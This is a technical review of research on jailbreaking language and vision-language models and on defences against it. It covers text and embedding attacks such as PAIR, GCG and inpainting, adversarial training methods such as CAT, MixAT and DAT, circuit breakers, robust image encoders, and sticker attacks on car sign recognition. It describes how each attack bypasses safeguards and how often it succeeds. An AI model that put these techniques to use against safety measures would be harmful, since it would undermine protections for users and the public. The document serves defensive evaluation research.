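An attacker who can try several methods needs only one of them to work. Dékány and colleagues therefore count a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeds on it, and report the percentage of broken requests as the "at least one" success rate. Suppose there are four requests, and one attack succeeds on requests 1 and 2 while another succeeds on requests 2 and 3. Each attack has a 50% success rate, but the "at least one" rate is 75%.

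On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeds on 36 of the 40 requests (90.0%) without a defence and on 33 (82.5%) with CAT. Of those 33, PAIR alone breaks 28, and the other attacks add five more. The mean over the seven rows of the table falls much further, from 48.2% to 22.9%.

The choice of attacks can make a defence look even better. In their tests of WARDEN, the reweighted version of CAT, Zhang and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 6.25% against a CAT-trained Llama3-8B. The average covers direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, all of which keep the original request.

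The worst-case rate has drawbacks too. It can only rise as testers add attacks, so rates from different sets of attacks are not comparable. It also accumulates errors by the judge, the model that decides whether a reply is harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe replies, and the errors were independent, at least one of seven attacks would appear to succeed on about 19% of requests, even against a model that never gave a harmful reply. The judge in these tests must have done better than that, because the most robust model had a rate of only 5.0%.

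Results for partly robust models also vary widely by chance. Three runs of the attacks against the same released CAT version of Zephyr-7B gave worst-case rates of 70%, 40% and 55%.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

XSTest measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Undefended Llama3-8B answered 98.0% of the 250 requests, while the CAT-trained version answered 48.4%. On a simpler set of 40 harmless questions, the share fell from 100% to 65%.

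The CAT-trained model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 60.8% to 58.0%. The model refuses about half of the harmless requests that look harmful, yet PAIR gets a harmful reply to 70% of the harmful requests. Both results would be expected if the model refuses requests based on their wording, since PAIR can remove the words that trigger a refusal.

### Why did Fu and Wang find PAIR less successful?

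Fu and Wang found that PAIR had a low success rate against their CAT models, and they write that CAT can defend against both attacks that insert tokens and attacks that rewrite the prompt. Several differences between the experiments might explain the disagreement.

Fu and Wang used an L2 budget of 0.05 per token, while Dékány and colleagues list 0.075 in their training settings, so a larger budget doesn't explain the difference in their results. Other aspects of training strength may still matter. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAIR's success rate fell from 30% to 13% when Llama3-8B was trained with a version of CAT that had practically no norm limit and no loss thresholds.

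Loss of usefulness plausibly explains why PAIR succeeds less often against some models, since a model that answers every request badly will also give PAIR bad answers. Fu and Wang's Mistral-7B lost most of its usefulness under CAT. The Mistral-7B that Dékány and colleagues trained lost much less, falling from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10 on the MT-Bench conversation test, and PAIR succeeded against it on 80% of requests. Loss of usefulness is a weaker explanation for Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed mostly useful in Fu and Wang's tests. The Llama3-8B results show that frequent refusals don't guarantee protection.

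Measured success rates depend heavily on the attack and the judge, even without a defence. PAIR succeeds on 67.5% of requests to undefended Llama3-8B in Dékány and colleagues' tests but on 30% in Hu and colleagues'. Dékány and colleagues allowed 20 parallel searches of three steps each, while Hu and colleagues allowed one search of 20 steps. The two groups also used different requests, different models to write the attacks and different judges. Differences like these could account for much of Fu and Wang's low figure. Fu and Wang's scoring rule probably doesn't explain it, because they tried each attack prompt five times, which should raise the success rate.

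Chance may also contribute. PAIR's success rate against the released Zephyr model was 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% in the three runs, and 20.8% in a test on 240 requests. But it ranged from 65% to 80% on the five other models that Dékány and colleagues trained with CAT, which is too consistent to be due to chance.

Differences in attack strength and lost usefulness are therefore the most likely causes. Running the same version of PAIR with the same judge against both groups' models would show how much each contributes.

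### Centring the L2 ball on rewritten requests

MixAT, the method that Dékány and colleagues propose, keeps CAT's loss and its L2 balls but changes what the balls surround. For a harmful request x, let R(x) be the set of its rewritten versions. MixAT trains on the set

N(x) = { x′ + δ : x′ is in R(x) and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

Here x′ + δ means the embeddings of the rewritten request plus a small perturbation. The search starts from the rewritten request, so the perturbation doesn't have to cover the distance between the original wording and the new one.

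MixAT rewrites each harmful request in half of the batches using one of PAP's 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random. It then trains on all the batches as CAT does.

The table below shows results for six models. The first three number columns give the "at least one" attack success rate, and the last three give the percentage of XSTest's harmless requests that each model answered.

| Model | Any attack, undefended | Any attack, CAT | Any attack, MixAT | XSTest, undefended | XSTest, CAT | XSTest, MixAT |
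|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100 | 67.5 | 15.0 | 98.8 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 | 95.0 | 52.5 | 99.2 | 68.8 | 55.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 90.0 | 82.5 | 25.0 | 98.0 | 48.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 100 | 82.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 73.2 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 92.5 | 15.0 | 99.2 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 82.5 | 7.5 | 98.8 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

MixAT is far more robust than CAT on every model. According to the paper's abstract, MixAT's worst-case attack success rate is below 20%, while the rates for earlier defences are above 50%. Neither claim holds for Llama3-8B, where the rate is 25.0% for MixAT and 40.0% for a released model trained with latent adversarial training.

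MixAT trains on PAP, so its resistance to PAP is expected. Its resistance to PAIR and TAP is better evidence of transfer, because it does not train on either. PAIR and TAP each succeed on only 2.5% of requests against Llama3-8B trained with MixAT. Robustness to one kind of rewriting seems to carry over to others, much as training on rectangles helped image models resist stickers of other shapes.

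Training only on unperturbed rewritten requests gives less protection. On Llama3-8B, it lowered PAIR's success rate to 22.5% but left GCG's at 52.5%, slightly above the undefended rate. DualAT, which trains on perturbed original requests and unperturbed rewritten ones in separate batches, is more effective, but still less so than MixAT. Dékány and colleagues compared the two methods on Zephyr-7B at nine mixing ratios. MixAT had the lower worst-case attack success rate at eight of them, and averaged 13.9% over all nine, compared with 37.8% for DualAT. Perturbing rewritten requests therefore protects the model more than perturbing the originals.

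The perturbed prompts also have to be updated as the model changes during training. In one experiment, computing them all against the original model before training began raised the worst-case attack success rate from 15% to 25% on Zephyr-7B and from 25% to 55% on Llama3-8B.

The extra robustness doesn't reduce refusals of harmless requests. MixAT answers fewer XSTest questions than CAT on four of the six models. Small differences mean little, because three MixAT runs on Zephyr-7B with different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8%. When every batch used rewritten requests, the model answered 93.6% and had a worst-case rate of only 12.5%, but when 90% of batches used them, it answered only 53.6%. If repeated runs confirmed the 93.6% result, perturbing the short original requests would be a likely cause of the refusals.

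GCG remains MixAT's main weakness on Llama3-8B, with a 22.5% success rate. Adding some GCG prompts to training reduced that rate to 2.5% and the worst-case rate to 15.0%, but took about eight times as much compute.

### Training on a wider range of prompts

Hu and colleagues tested the version of MixAT with GCG prompts on Llama3-8B and found at least one successful attack for 77% of requests. Dékány and colleagues reported 15.0%, and almost all of the difference comes from one new attack, inpainting. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage, to produce prompts that would naturally come before a given harmful reply.

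Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to training prompts that represent too little of the language people might use. They argue that earlier adversarial training methods neglected this problem and worked on finding the worst perturbation around each training prompt, so models learned to refuse complicated computed attacks but not simple rephrasings.

Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses the diffusion model to supply the missing prompts. With y for a harmful reply and x for a generated prompt, it solves

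minimise over θ: the average over y and x of [ the maximum over δ of L(x + δ, y) ] + λ · D

L is CAT's adversarial loss. D measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have moved from the original model's, and λ weights D. For each harmful behaviour, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 most effective, for a total of 1,600.

The tests used Llama3-8B and 100 requests from JailbreakBench, another standard collection. Best-of-N sends many copies of a request, each with random typographical changes. "Diffusion only" trains on the generated prompts without perturbing them. All figures are percentages.

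| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

"Any attack" also includes repeatedly sampling replies to the unaltered request, which succeeded on at most 2% of requests for CAT, MixAT and DAT. Best-of-N succeeded on 0% of requests for CAT, which suggests that CAT can recognise a request when it is misspelled but not when it is thoroughly rewritten.

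DAT's lead depends entirely on the inpainting attack. Adding up the other attacks' success rates shows that, without inpainting, at least one attack would succeed on no more than 10% of requests for MixAT and between 8% and 18% for DAT. Including inpainting favours DAT, because DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that the attack uses.

There is better evidence that the quality of the training prompts matters. Hu and colleagues compared models after matching them for how often they answered harmless requests. Replacing the 16 most effective training prompts per behaviour with the 16 least effective cut resistance to inpainting from 78% to 39%. Training with a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%.

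They also prove a bound on how much is lost by training on generated prompts:

|R_real − R_generated| ≤ 2Mε

R_real is the average worst-case loss over real prompts that lead to harmful replies, R_generated is the same average over the diffusion model's prompts, and M is the loss's largest possible magnitude. Here ε is the average gap between the real and generated distributions of prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1, not a norm budget. At ε = 0.5, the bound is half the largest possible difference, so it is useful only if the diffusion model is very accurate. Hu and colleagues do not measure ε. The theorem also covers all the prompts the diffusion model generates, whereas DAT trains on the most effective 1.6% of them.

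The L2 constraint has almost no effect in these experiments because Hu and colleagues set the radius to 10 million for both CAT and DAT. Only the number of gradient steps limits the perturbation. Without any limit, x + δ could be any sequence of vectors of the same length as x. An exact search would then find the same worst case for every prompt with the same number of tokens and the same harmful reply, so varying the wording would make no difference. The wording matters because the search stops after 20 steps, when its result still depends on the starting point.

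CAT still fails on 88% of requests under inpainting even when trained with a practically unlimited L2 ball, so a larger L2 budget is unlikely to solve the problem. Perturbations do help when the model trains on the right prompts. Under Best-of-N, the model trained on generated prompts without perturbations fails on 88% of requests, while DAT, which uses both, fails on 0%.

### Translations, tenses and conversations

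Hu and colleagues use past-tense and translated requests as their main examples of what adversarial training misses, citing earlier studies that jailbroke models with them. Neither they nor Dékány and colleagues test such requests, so we don't yet know whether DAT or MixAT resists them better than CAT does.

Ordinary safety-trained models respond to translation in very different ways. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated versions of 200 HarmBench requests into dozens of languages and tried them on eight open models, none of them a CAT model. These are results for five of the eight:

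| Model | Success in original English | Average success after translation |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Olmo scored zero in English but still failed on translated requests, while Llama-3.3 did better in other languages than in English. The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can choose a model's weakest language. Embedding-space training on English requests could fail in the same way as Olmo, but that would need its own test.

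Jailbreaks spread over several turns are a further problem, because the harmful aim may be clear only from the whole conversation. Nathaniel Li and colleagues concluded in 2024 that language-model defences were not yet robust to people using such jailbreaks. PAIR's success rates don't measure this kind of attack, because each of its repeated attempts is a separate prompt.

### Embedding changes with no limit

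Attackers need access to a model's internals to change its embeddings directly, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) argued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that such attacks deserve attention as a threat in their own right. Harmful instructions or misinformation produced on a private computer can do damage even if the attacker never uses a commercial service.

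The attack works quickly because gradients can change all the vectors at once, and the vectors don't have to match real tokens or stay within a fixed distance of their starting values. Schwinn and colleagues got Llama2-7b-chat to begin by agreeing to the request in every case, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. Models that begin by agreeing usually go on to answer, but useful content does not always follow, and in some cases the model began repeating a phrase.

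Xhonneux and colleagues' own test showed that CAT offers little protection against attacks without a norm limit. Hu and colleagues trained with practically no limit but didn't test their models against such attacks. Even a model that withstood them would be unsafe if an attacker had its weights, because the attacker could retrain it to stop refusing.

### How re-tests changed the verdict on circuit breakers

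Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are an alternative to adversarial training. The method retrains a model to divert the internal activations that lead to harmful text before the text appears. Zou and colleagues reported that embedding attacks with no norm limit succeeded on only 15.7% of requests to a protected Mistral-7B and 9.6% to a protected Llama-3-8B.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, doubted these figures because attacks with no limit had succeeded every time in other fields. They repeated the test with the same models and evaluation script, and made three changes to the attack without tuning it:

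| Test | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Different optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies judged per request | 100% | 100% |

The last step gives the attacker more chances, so part of that increase comes from the scoring. The middle row already shows, without those extra chances, that the original attack was too weak. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 of the replies judged harmful and found one that was misjudged, though other replies to the same request were harmful.

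This result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand unlimited embedding attacks, but it is weak evidence about text attacks. The same method also succeeded every time against three ordinary models. Schwinn and Geisler call the attack an unrealistically strong test for proprietary models and recommend it mainly as a check on the evaluation, since an unlimited attack that often fails is probably faulty.

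Later text attacks had mixed success. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B with circuit breakers, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and PAIR on 9%, but Best-of-N succeeded on 56% and inpainting on 92%. The model answered 67.2% of XSTest's harmless requests, far more than the CAT or DAT models, but its training had included XSTest.

In adaptive evaluations in 2025 and 2026, researchers tuned their attacks to each defence and broke most of the published language-model defences they tested. The tests of MixAT and DAT used standard attacks, none designed specifically for either method. The attack success rates from these tests are therefore best read as minimums for what a determined attacker could achieve.

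## Does a robust image encoder prevent jailbreaks through images?

A robust image encoder makes a vision-language model much harder to jailbreak with noise added to an image, often even when the noise far exceeds the encoder's training budget. Some of these jailbreaks still succeed. The benefit against images that contain text is smaller and hard to interpret, and there is little evidence of any benefit against text-only jailbreaks. All of these findings come from encoders trained with L-infinity budgets.

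### How a picture can act as a prompt

A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model. LLaVA-1.5, the open model in most of these tests, takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. The encoder φ divides a 336 by 336 photograph into squares 14 pixels wide and outputs 576 vectors, one per square. A small network P, the projection, converts each of them into a vector of the same length as a token embedding. Apart from some fixed text, the language model then receives the list

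P(φ(x)₁), …, P(φ(x)₅₇₆), E(v₁), …, E(vₙ)

where x is the photograph and E(v₁) to E(vₙ) are the embeddings of the typed request. It processes both kinds of vector in the same way.

Unlike typed tokens, image vectors aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. Changing a pixel slightly moves them slightly, in a direction that an attacker can compute from gradients. An ordinary user who uploads a picture therefore has some of the freedom of an embedding-space attack, but can only use vectors that the encoder can produce.

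*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that perturbed images easily made multimodal models produce harmful text. By contrast, the text attacks of the time could fail against safety-trained models even when a brute-force search found inputs that worked.

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* that a single perturbed image could jailbreak a model for many different requests. They used PGD to optimize an image that makes the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then paired that image with other harmful requests. Most tests of robust encoders use this attack.

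An attacker may be able to jailbreak a model with access only to its image encoder, which is often public. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) describes harmless-looking images made this way, without access to the language model. This makes the encoder a natural place for a defence.

### Training the encoder to hold its output steady

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, fine-tune CLIP's encoder without using any labels. Their method, FARE, solves

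minimise over φ: the average over images x of [ the maximum over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂² ]

where φ₀ is the original encoder. The inner loop searches for an altered image z whose vector is as far as possible from the one that CLIP originally gave the clean image. The outer loop then reduces that distance. Because the clean image is itself in the ball, training also keeps its vector close to the original. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

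FARE resembles Dai and colleagues' variation regulariser, which also limits how far an attacker can push a network's features. If every image in the ball has vectors within a distance r of the original vectors, and the projection P stretches distances by at most a factor of K, then the vectors that the language model receives move by at most Kr. FARE thus turns an L-infinity limit on pixel changes into an L2 limit on changes to the language model's input, but it doesn't guarantee a value of r, because training only reduces the distances that its search finds.

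Schlarmann and colleagues trained encoders with L-infinity budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, using two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. They compared FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that trains the encoder to classify attacked ImageNet photographs correctly.

### Noise within the training budget

Small perturbation budgets are realistic for an attacker who posts doctored pictures online to deceive other people's AI assistants, because the change has to go unnoticed. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user and can upload any picture. That may be why none of the main papers on robust encoders reports a jailbreak test within the perturbation budget used in training.

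Schlarmann and colleagues report forced-output attacks, which try to make the model produce an exact string, such as a link or a false claim. With the original encoder, LLaVA produced the attacker's string in all 150 attempts at each of two perturbation budgets, 2/255 and 4/255. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, it never produced the string at either budget. The attack ran for 10,000 steps. They found that 500 steps were much less effective, so a weaker test would have made the original encoder look safer than it was.

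The protection was no longer complete at 8/255, twice the training budget. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) made a FARE model produce their chosen output in 12% of attempts.

Attackers can still do considerable damage within the perturbation budget. A 4/255 attack meant only to spoil the captions from LLaVA with the FARE encoder cut their score for agreement with human captions from 102.4 to 40.9. The attack evidently still changes the encoder's output, but not in a way that makes LLaVA produce a chosen sentence. A jailbreak may need less control than forcing a specific sentence, because many different responses would count as success.

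### Noise beyond the training budget

Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' attack separately against LLaVA with each encoder, using budgets 4 to 16 times the training budget. The table shows how many of 40 harmful requests succeeded.

| Encoder | Clean image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 12 | 24 | 28 | 36 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 23 |
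| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 23 |

With noise of 16/255, the attacker succeeds on 12 more requests against the original encoder but only two more against FARE. At 64/255, the increases are 24 and 10. FARE's robustness therefore extends well beyond the noise level used in training, though it weakens as the noise grows. Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, since better attacks may follow.

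These results also suggest that noise within the training budget of 4/255 would add very few jailbreaks, provided the search at 16/255 came close to the best attack, because any noise allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255.

In 2025, Malik and colleagues tested two larger encoders, ViT-H (632 million parameters) and ViT-G (1 billion). Other researchers had adversarially trained both on web-scale collections of images and captions and then on ImageNet, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's projection and language model to work with each encoder. They then paired attacked images with about 1,200 prompts designed to draw out toxic text and counted the toxic replies. Sim-CLIP is another fine-tuned version of CLIP, similar to FARE.

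| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| ViT-H | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| ViT-G | 139 | 137 | 231 |

ViT-G more than halves the number of toxic replies at every budget. FARE does the same at 16/255 but produces more of them than the original encoder at 128/255. These counts come from the paper's appendix. The main text presents the 64/255 results as the 128/255 results, which hides FARE's failure and overstates ViT-G's robustness at that budget.

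Small differences in the table mean little. The original encoder's count of toxic replies falls from 573 to 503 as the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255, although a larger budget can't weaken the best possible attack. Either the search missed better attacks, or the images it found worked less well on these prompts. The table also has no column for clean images, so we can't tell how many of the toxic replies the noise caused.

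At the largest budget, 128/255, an attacker can do more than add noise. They can blend the photograph evenly with any other picture, including a page of text, because blending in a picture with weight w changes no colour value by more than w. At 4/255, the other picture could have a weight of less than 2%.

Attackers can also create an image from scratch. In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs*, Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues (2025) optimised a single synthetic image to override the safeguards of several models, and reported success rates of up to 93% on some of them. Neither of Malik and colleagues' papers tests robust encoders against this attack.

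### Training the language model on attacked images

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) adversarially trained the projection and the language model together while keeping the encoder fixed. They used an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

The training failed with the original CLIP encoder. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model had no robustness under the strongest attack. With a robust encoder, the training raised accuracy on questions about attacked images from 25.9% to 30.2% under the strongest attack at 8/255.

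The extra training helped slightly against jailbreaks. Under Qi and colleagues' attack, it reduced toxic replies from 217 to 196 at 16/255, from 272 to 252 at 64/255 and from 271 to 261 at 128/255. These reductions are much smaller than the unexplained drop of 70 in the original encoder's results.

The 2026 paper's baseline is also in doubt. All 21 of its published figures are identical to those for ViT-H in the 2025 paper, although the 2026 paper names a different encoder. The two papers therefore can't count as independent evidence that robust encoders reduce jailbreaks.

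A robust encoder also needs to be the only encoder that passes images to the language model. Some systems use two encoders to capture more detail. In 2025, Malik and colleagues found that under a 4/255 attack, the caption score was 93.2 with ViT-G alone but 18.1 when ViT-G was combined with the original CLIP encoder. They did not test jailbreaks on the combined model, but an attacker could presumably exploit the weaker encoder in the same way.

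Robust encoders can also make models worse at handling ordinary conditions. Between the lightest and heaviest simulated fog, the caption score fell by 14% with the original encoder, 57% with ViT-G and 84% with FARE.

### Pictures that carry words or harmful content

There is little reason to expect a robust encoder to block a readable instruction in an image. FARE trains the encoder to reproduce CLIP's original output for each image, including a photograph of a written sentence. A perfect FARE encoder would therefore encode the words exactly as CLIP does, even if the image were slightly perturbed. Large-scale adversarial training has a different objective, but it also aims to preserve what an image shows.

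Adding black letters to a white background also changes an image by far more than the training limit. Each letter pixel changes by the full colour range, about 64 times the 4/255 limit, and an L2 radius of 3 allows only three pixels to change that much.

Malik and colleagues tested this kind of attack in 2025 with HADES, which moves the harmful part of a request from the typed text into the picture, as written words. HADES also adds a generated image of harmful content, and it requires no access to the model's internals. They used 600 harmful instructions about violence, finance, privacy and animals. The table lists each model's average attack success rate and its accuracy on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in ordinary photographs.

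| Encoder | HADES success rate | TextVQA accuracy, clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| FARE | 55.9% | 33.4% |
| Sim-CLIP | 55.8% | 24.9% |
| ViT-G | 48.1% | 24.3% |
| ViT-H | 45.4% | 25.1% |

HADES's success rate is 6 to 17 points lower with the four robust encoders than with the original, but the attack still works on nearly half of the requests even with the most resistant encoder. Part of the improvement may come from the fact that all four read text in images less well than the original, since a model can't act on a harmful word it can't make out.

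Reading ability can't fully explain these results, though, because Sim-CLIP and ViT-H have almost the same TextVQA accuracy but differ by about 10 points in HADES success rate. ViT-H may represent the harmful picture differently, or training the language model to work with a new encoder may have changed how often it refuses.

The published results don't separate the effect of the written words from that of the harmful picture. Testing each alone, with the same instructions typed as a control, would show whether the robust encoders resist the attack or just encode less of its content.

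### Requests typed as text

Text-only jailbreaks bypass the image encoder. FARE leaves the language model unchanged, so these jailbreaks work exactly as they did before. FARE also made little difference to plain harmful requests accompanied by an ordinary picture. In the clean-image column of Schlarmann and colleagues' results, 12 of 40 such requests succeeded with the original encoder and 13 with FARE. They acknowledge that the language side needs its own defence.

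The larger encoders come with retrained language models, which could respond differently to typed requests. Every jailbreak test in Malik and colleagues' two papers includes an adversarial image, so we don't know whether joint training also helps against text-only jailbreaks, as training on perturbed token embeddings does against adversarial suffixes.

### What is known about L2 budgets

The experiments above don't measure how an L2-trained encoder would perform. However, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes L2 certificates for harmful requests, using an adapted form of randomized smoothing. The method adds noise only to the image, and a second model judges each reply harmful or harmless. If most replies are harmless, that verdict has the usual certified radius, σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is a lower bound on the probability of a harmless reply.

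The judge can make mistakes, so the share of replies it calls harmless, q, may differ from the true share. If it misjudges both kinds of reply at the same rate e, the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, p is 0.944. Seferis and colleagues prove that using q in place of p is safe whenever q is above 0.5 and e is below 0.5.

That result depends on the two error rates being equal. Suppose a judge misses 20% of harmful replies but never misjudges a harmless one. If it calls 90% of replies harmless, the true share is 87.5%. With σ = 0.5, using 90% would give a radius of 0.64, but the correct radius is 0.58.

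The certificate also covers only the majority verdict, not each individual reply. With p = 0.9, one noisy copy in ten leads to a harmful reply, and at the edge of the certified radius that proportion could reach one half. An operator would have to use the vote as a filter and then choose a reply that the judge accepted.

Certified radii are also tiny compared with the perturbations in these jailbreak tests. L-infinity noise of 16/255 on a 336 by 336 picture can have an L2 norm of 36.5, and even the training budget of 4/255 allows a norm of 9.1. With 10,000 noisy copies, certifying a radius of 9.1 would require σ of at least 2.8, nearly three times the full range of a colour value. That much noise would hide almost all of the picture. Seferis and colleagues argue that far fewer copies can suffice with little loss, but with a 0.1% chance of error allowed, even a unanimous vote over 100 copies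 can certify a radius of at most 1.5σ.

The best available guide to L2-trained encoders is Kang and colleagues' comparison of image classifiers, in which the choice of norm made little difference at budgets as small as these encoders' 4/255. An L2-trained encoder would therefore probably reduce noise jailbreaks about as much as these encoders do, although the classifiers in that comparison were much smaller than CLIP and performed a simpler task. Changing the norm is unlikely to do much to stop jailbreaks that use instructions written in the image, because an encoder that preserves what a picture shows will also preserve its words.

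## Do laboratory robustness scores predict how deployed systems fare?

Laboratory robustness scores do not reliably predict how deployed systems fare, and they err in both directions. Printed attacks that fooled research models about half the time rarely worked on commercial cars. But digital perturbations small enough for a norm-bounded benchmark succeed most of the time against leading commercial models that accept images. None of these tests directly compares a product's performance with the norm-based score of its own network, because computing a white-box score requires weights that manufacturers keep private.

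### What a product adds to a model

A RobustBench score describes one network that classifies one image at a time, attacked by someone who has its weights. Real attackers rarely face a model in isolation, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out. A product differs from the bare model in several ways:

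- *Hidden weights.* An outsider can't compute gradients from the product's own network, so a white-box score is too gloomy, unless attacks built on public models also work on the product.
- *Cameras and image processing.* These often erase faint perturbations, which makes a norm score too gloomy about small changes to real objects. It is too hopeful about strong printed patterns, which no norm limits.
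- *Memory over many frames.* A car that remembers a road sign has to recognise it only once. A single-image score is then too gloomy about attacks that hide signs and too hopeful about attacks that fake them.
- *Input and output filters.* A second model can block a request or reply that the main model mishandles, so a score for the main model alone is too gloomy.
- *Account monitoring.* A provider can suspend a user who sends hundreds of suspicious requests. Scores that allow unlimited attempts are too gloomy about such attackers, but monitoring does little against an attack prepared elsewhere.
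- *Frequent updates.* A score describes one version. It becomes too gloomy when the developer patches a known weakness, and too hopeful when someone finds a better attack or an update introduces a new weakness.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such results hold across several cars.

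Wang and colleagues used four car models from 2023 and 2024, whose identities they partly concealed under an agreement with the manufacturers. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, with one car recognising both, so there were five functions to attack. They reproduced three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed stickers to hide a sign from a detector. They designed each attack against two public detectors, for a total of 30 combinations of attack, detector and function, and drove towards each altered sign three times.

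The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on research models the attacks had not been designed for.

The published rates did not even rank the attacks correctly. FTE, which had the highest rate (89.8%), failed against every car, while RP2, which had the lowest (18.9%), produced one of the two successes. Poor reproduction is an unlikely explanation, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals, or better, against the detectors they were designed for.

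The low average also understates the risk for owners of the vulnerable car. An attacker needs only one sticker design that works, and two of the six hid a stop sign from that car on every run.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes every car sold by five brands, even though they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

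### How memory changes the outcome

To test whether the cars stored sign detections, Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, although ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

Divide the approach to a sign into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect the sign and remember it. Let f₁ to f_m be the attack's probabilities of success on each stretch. If the stretches are independent, then

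P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

An attacker who hides a sign must succeed on every stretch, while one who fakes a sign needs to succeed on only one. With five stretches and a 50% chance of success on each, the hiding attack works 3.1% of the time and the faking attack 96.9%.

Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs outdoors, ran the footage through research detectors, and applied this calculation to the results. For each attack, the table compares the average share of frames in which the attack hid the sign with the calculated chance that the sign would stay hidden from a car with memory. "Known" means the detector the attack was designed for, and "unseen" is an average over six others.

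| Attack | Frames fooled, known | Sign stays hidden, known | Frames fooled, unseen | Sign stays hidden, unseen | Successes on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% | 0 of 10 |

RP2's results show why the two measures differ so much. The attack fooled the detector it was designed against in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so a car that keeps track of detections across frames has a good chance of registering the sign.

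The calculation probably exaggerates the effect, because an attack's results on neighbouring stretches of road are not independent. A sticker that works at 12 metres will often work at 10 metres too. If every attack in the earlier example either succeeded on all five stretches or failed on all five, both types of attack would work 50% of the time.

Memory of stop signs can't fully explain the results on the commercial cars. The only car that the attacks fooled had such memory, and the only car without it withstood all six sticker designs. Wang and colleagues describe memory only as a potential major factor. The cars may also use networks that differ greatly from the public detectors.

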